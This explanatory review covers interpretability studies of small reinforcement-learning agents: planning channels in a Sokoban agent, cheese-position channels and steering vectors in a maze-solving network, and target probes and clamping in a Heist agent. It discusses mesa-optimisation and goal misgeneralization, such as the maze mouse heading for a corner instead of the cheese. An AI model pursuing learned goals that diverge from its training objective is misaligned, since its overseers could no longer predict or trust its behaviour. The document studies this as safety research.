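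When a path reaches a wall, the network produces negative activations there. These spread back along the path and weaken it, so that another route can replace it. The researchers tested this in cases where part of a path had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the short-term figure is lower because negative activations have other functions in those channels.

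One of these functions is to choose between routes. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger route can suppress the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used their understanding of the weights to improve the agent. On boards larger than those in training, paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the agent solve winding levels of up to 25×25 squares. Before this change, it had failed on those larger than 15×15.

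The researchers found similar path channels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of these also had the same inhibition between directions. But they fully analysed only one network, and some of its behaviour remains unexplained. For instance, they don't know what makes the agent sometimes push one box part of the way, switch to another and then return to the first.

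### Does the agent search and evaluate its plans?

Researchers have now established fairly well that the agent represents future routes and that these representations affect its behaviour. They disagree about whether it compares possible plans by predicting their results.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. In some levels, the decoded plan at first had two boxes going to the same target, and later had one of them going elsewhere. In others, the researchers added a wall across a planned route, and the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in some levels but not in others.

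These examples show that the agent revises bad plans, but not that it assigns a value to each plan and picks the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues counted only the latter as search and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do it. A linear probe on a whole layer predicted the agent's own estimate of future reward almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.977, but the researchers could not find separate values for competing plans. They suspect that the probe was in effect counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since the number of remaining steps largely determines the reward.

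The researchers also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm. If the agent searched like A*, it should have needed more extra time on levels where A* had to examine more positions. They found no clear relationship, which counts against a close resemblance to A*, but the agent could be searching in another way.

The 2025 paper is more favourable to the idea that the agent evaluates plans. It likens the strength of a path's activation to a value, because targets strengthen paths, obstacles weaken them and the network selects the stronger path. However, these strengths do not reflect the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations do not seem to take length into account.

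Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished paths in the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the agent took the longer route. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter route. The agent normally prefers short routes, apparently because they take fewer ticks to complete and can then suppress competing routes.

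The experiment suggests that the agent's preference for shorter paths is a by-product of how paths spread across the board, although an observer of its normal play could reasonably conclude that it aims to save steps. A probe might therefore find no stored objective of saving steps to edit.

The network compares routes and rejects those that run into obstacles, but it appears to choose one through a race between them rather than by estimating each route's reward. Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends partly on the definition.

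The same question affects the broader claim that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a network that has learned to pursue its own goals through internal reasoning. These goals may differ from its training objective. The blog post *Pacing Outside the Box* presented the Sokoban agent as a clear example, and the 2025 paper makes the same claim. It identifies the path channels as part of the agent's learned values and notes that these values differ harmlessly from the training reward by ignoring the penalty for each step.

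The evidence for an internal planning process is strong, but the goal of getting boxes onto targets may exist only in the weights that start and extend the paths. Editing a path changes only how the agent carries out that goal. The network also has eight channels that mostly mark the positions of targets. The reported steering tests did not include these channels, so it is unknown whether moving a target in them would make the agent push a box to the new place.

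## What happened when researchers moved the target inside maze-solving networks?

Researchers have edited the activations that mark a target's position in maze-solving networks, which the Sokoban steering tests did not do. In the cheese maze, changing one activation was often enough to send the mouse to a different place. In a second game, adding the same number to every activation in a layer made the agent fetch a different key. It is less clear whether these edits change the agent's goal or only its information about the maze.

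### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of their maze network. In version n, the cheese appeared on a random free square of the n×n block in the upper right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied version 5, which has 15 convolutional layers. The mouse starts in the lower left, and walking to the upper right corner did not guarantee the training reward, because the cheese could be several squares away.

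When the cheese could be anywhere, this mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues analysed about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. Logistic regression on three distances was 82.4% accurate, which is 38% of the possible improvement. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was:

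- farther from the upper right corner in a straight line
- more steps away from the decision square
- farther from the decision square in a straight line

The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. The regression shows that the outcome is partly predictable, but the effect of the number of steps could have a simpler cause. The network outputs a probability for each move, and the mouse's move is sampled from these probabilities. If the mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.98, it completes a 10-step route without an error 82% of the time, but a 40-step route 45% of the time.

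Random errors don't explain why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more. The cheese's distance from the corner was the most useful of the three distances, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a more surprising predictor, since only the number of steps affects how quickly the mouse can get there. However, leaving out that distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

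### Eleven channels found by eye

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes how Grietzer noticed, while looking through the channels, that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive spot moved with it. The team looked through the rest and found eleven such channels in total, without training a probe.

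A linear probe could read the cheese's position from a channel like this. Suppose that a_ij, the activation in row i and column j, is c at the cheese and −d everywhere else. If the cheese is in column x, then

Σ_ij j a_ij = (c + d) x − d Σ_ij j

The last term is constant, so a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias gives x. The same method gives the row.

Before the team published its results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* how likely linear probes on this layer were to recover the cheese's coordinates with more than 70% accuracy. Most respondents gave a probability between 60% and 80%. The question did not define accuracy for coordinates, and one respondent could not decide whether 70% accuracy was high or low.

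Turner promised a retrospective on the forecasts, but the team's collected posts, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), do not include one. The closest result comes from *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), which trained linear probes on the same network in a maze without inner walls. With 10,000 activations from the same layer, a probe predicted the distance between mouse and cheese with an R² of 0.98, so a probe for the coordinates would probably also work.

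### Does the mouse use these channels?

Setting channel 55 to zero made the mouse seek the cheese slightly less, without other visible effects. One would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry similar information. Mini and colleagues tested all eleven together by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze and checking whether the most likely move at the decision square changed.

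In 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The walls differed in both cases, so the gap is good evidence that the policy uses the cheese position encoded in these channels. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something else that affects the move.

A second measure gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in the network's move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. As a control, they also resampled eleven other channels.

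| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels contained only the cheese's position, the first number would be zero. It is 70% of the number beside it, so by this measure most of the effect does not depend on moving the cheese. Turner and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than they would expect if their account were right. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves. They also point out that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few important ones. The test at decision squares is more relevant, because there is little to decide in a corridor.

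### Changing one activation

Resampling changes eleven channels at once. Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the location where they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked better for targets near the route from the start to the upper right corner than for targets farther from it.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted every reachable square in turn. For a shortest path of t steps, they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities π(a_i | s_i) that the network gave to the correct moves:

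P = (π(a_0 | s_0) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^{1/t}

Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable, but it also makes the scores look high. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. On a 10-step path with that score, the mouse would make all ten moves correctly only about 1.3% of the time. This does not mean that the edit usually fails, because the average combines squares that are easy to target with others that are almost impossible.

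Editing all eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. The best edit strength was lower, at +1.0 per channel, which suggests that the channels' effects add up. Even very strong edits to one channel did not work as well as editing several. The network therefore appears to have several copies of the cheese's position and to use more than one of them.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. That is plausible, but the edits may also have been less effective because a single high value doesn't match the pattern that real cheese produces in the eleven channels. Copying the channels' activations from a run with cheese on the target square could separate these explanations. If this still worked less well than real cheese, the missing information would have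 to be elsewhere in the network.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it?

In the comments on the team's post, a reader asked why channel 55 should be part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, an agent should update that belief, but its goal of reaching the cheese need not change.

Grietzer replied that the different channels seem to trigger pursuit of the cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally wherever the cheese is. On this view, changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations.

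The reader accepted the last point but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans, and Turner agreed. Their disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, but the two interpretations still predict different behaviour, and most of the evidence fits the belief interpretation better.

Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, with the mouse at the start. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse went. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

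Adding the cheese vector did not change how strongly the mouse sought the cheese. This makes sense if the vector means "there is cheese here", because the network's input already included the cheese. A vector for how much the mouse wants cheese should have made it seek the cheese more, unless that drive was already at its maximum.

The researchers also made a vector for the corner by comparing the original maze with one where the mouse could get farther into the upper right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. The team suspects that it raises the priority of going there, which would be closer to a motive. But the two mazes looked different, so the vector may instead represent an open path to the corner. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

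The network's activations also contain information about the cheese when the mouse does not act on it. In the maze without inner walls, *Exploring shard-like behavior* found that cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction only when it was nearby. Yet in most layers, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. They were still 90% accurate on the layer that outputs the move probabilities.

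*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) suggests that the mismatch between where the cheese is and where the mouse goes arises in the later layers of the network. Many channels in the last convolutional layer seem to indicate a direction to move. They lead to the cheese when it is in the training block, but often point to the upper right corner when it is elsewhere. If so, a probe in the middle of the network could read the cheese's position correctly even in a maze where the mouse walks away from it.

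A clearer test would need an agent whose task changes while its view of the cheese stays the same. For example, researchers could train a mouse that is told in each maze to reach the cheese, avoid it or reach a gem. They would then move the positive spot in the cheese channels elsewhere.

| Instruction | If the channels hold a belief about the cheese | If the channels hold the destination |
|---|---|---|
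| Reach the cheese | Goes to the new place | Goes to the new place |
| Avoid the cheese | Stays away from the new place | Goes to the new place |
| Reach the gem | Goes to the gem | Goes to the new place |

The cheese maze experiments covered only the first row, where both readings predict the same behaviour. If the channels turned out to encode a belief, the researcher would still have to find what makes the mouse approach the cheese under one instruction and avoid it under another.

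### An agent with four targets

A 2026 study from the University of Cape Town examined an agent with more than one target. In the game Heist, the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks, then reach a gem. The author trained a network with five convolutional layers, smaller than the one in the cheese maze, and used linear probes to predict the agent's current target and the direction to move.

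| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The author concludes that the network first identifies the target and then finds a route to it, but the peak score of 99.3% is not strong evidence that the network has chosen a target. The order of the keys is fixed, so the keys left in the maze determine the target, and the agent can see them. An observation baseline would show how much the network adds. The scores for direction are more informative because finding a route takes more work, but they do not rise steadily through the network.

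To see how the network distinguishes the targets, the author put each of the four objects in turn at the same place in a T-shaped maze. The same channels responded to all four objects, but with different average strengths. As the agent walked towards the object, the activations changed in nearly the same way for each one, with average correlations of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a.

If strength indicates the target, changing it everywhere might change which object the agent pursues. The author added one number, a, to every activation in a layer. For a linear readout with weights w_i, this changes the output by

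a Σ_i w_i

The edit contains no information about where anything is, but it can still favour one target if that target's weights have a larger sum.

One test used a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms. Without an edit, the agent collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 in layer 4a made it collect the green key first in 94%. The agent still found its way through the maze, so the edit had not simply damaged the network.

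Other targets were harder to select. For the red key, the best result was 52% in layer 4a, with an offset of −5.8, and 75% in layer 2a, with an offset of +0.30. For the gem, it was 50% in layer 1a but only 3% in layer 4a. The author tried many offsets and could not tell in advance which would select which object, so these figures reflect the best offsets rather than typical ones.

The author proposes that negative activations mark regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. A positive offset would then make the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This explanation does not predict that a negative offset favours the red key, and the author is unsure why it does.

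On this account, the offset may change the agent's information about how far the game has progressed, not its preference for one key over another. The agent would still follow the rule "blue, then green, then red", but start at the wrong step. As in the cheese maze, the edit would redirect the agent by giving it false information.

### Clamping and the normal range

In another experiment, the researcher set the layer's activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in every trial. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the three zeroed arms, whichever objects they held. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

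The policy therefore uses these channels to decide where to go. The result is weaker evidence about how the policy chooses between objects, because clamping leaves only one arm marked as worth visiting. Clamping is more like hiding the other three objects than giving the agent a new objective.

The author considers clamping stronger evidence than the other edits because these activations are sometimes zero in normal play. The offsets pushed the network outside its usual states, as did most of the successful single-location edits, which needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile. Such edits may redirect the agent through a mechanism it does not normally use. Clamping may still produce an unusual combination of activations, such as three empty-looking arms at the beginning of a game, even if each activation is within its normal range.

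### Chance accuracy next to the action

The probes on Heist's last layer scored about 20% for both the target and the direction, no better than guessing among four options. The author suggests that the information is lost as the network compresses it into move probabilities and an estimate of future reward. This can explain the low target score, since the agent may make the same move whether it is heading for a key or the gem, but it is a poor explanation for the low direction score.

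If the layer contains the scores from which the network computes its move probabilities, a linear probe can copy them by giving each move's own score a weight of 1 and all other scores a weight of 0. The probe would then predict the network's most probable move. If the agent makes that move 90% of the time, the probe predicts its moves with 90% accuracy. The Heist agent nearly always completed its levels, so its moves should usually match the correct direction too.

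A score of 21.1% therefore suggests a problem with the measurement. The probe may not have trained properly, for example because the scores were on an unsuitable scale, or the labels may not have matched the activations. Or the probed layer may have contained only the estimate of future reward, a single number that would contain little information about whether to turn left or right.

The first layer shows a similar anomaly: its probe scored 20.0% for the target, yet the author found single channels in that layer that detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer could use these channels and ignore the rest, but with so many inputs, it may have overfitted or failed to find the useful ones.

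A simple check would be to train the last-layer probe to predict the network's own most probable move. If the probe still scored 21%, the problem would be the probe or the choice of activations, because the network computes that move directly from its output scores.
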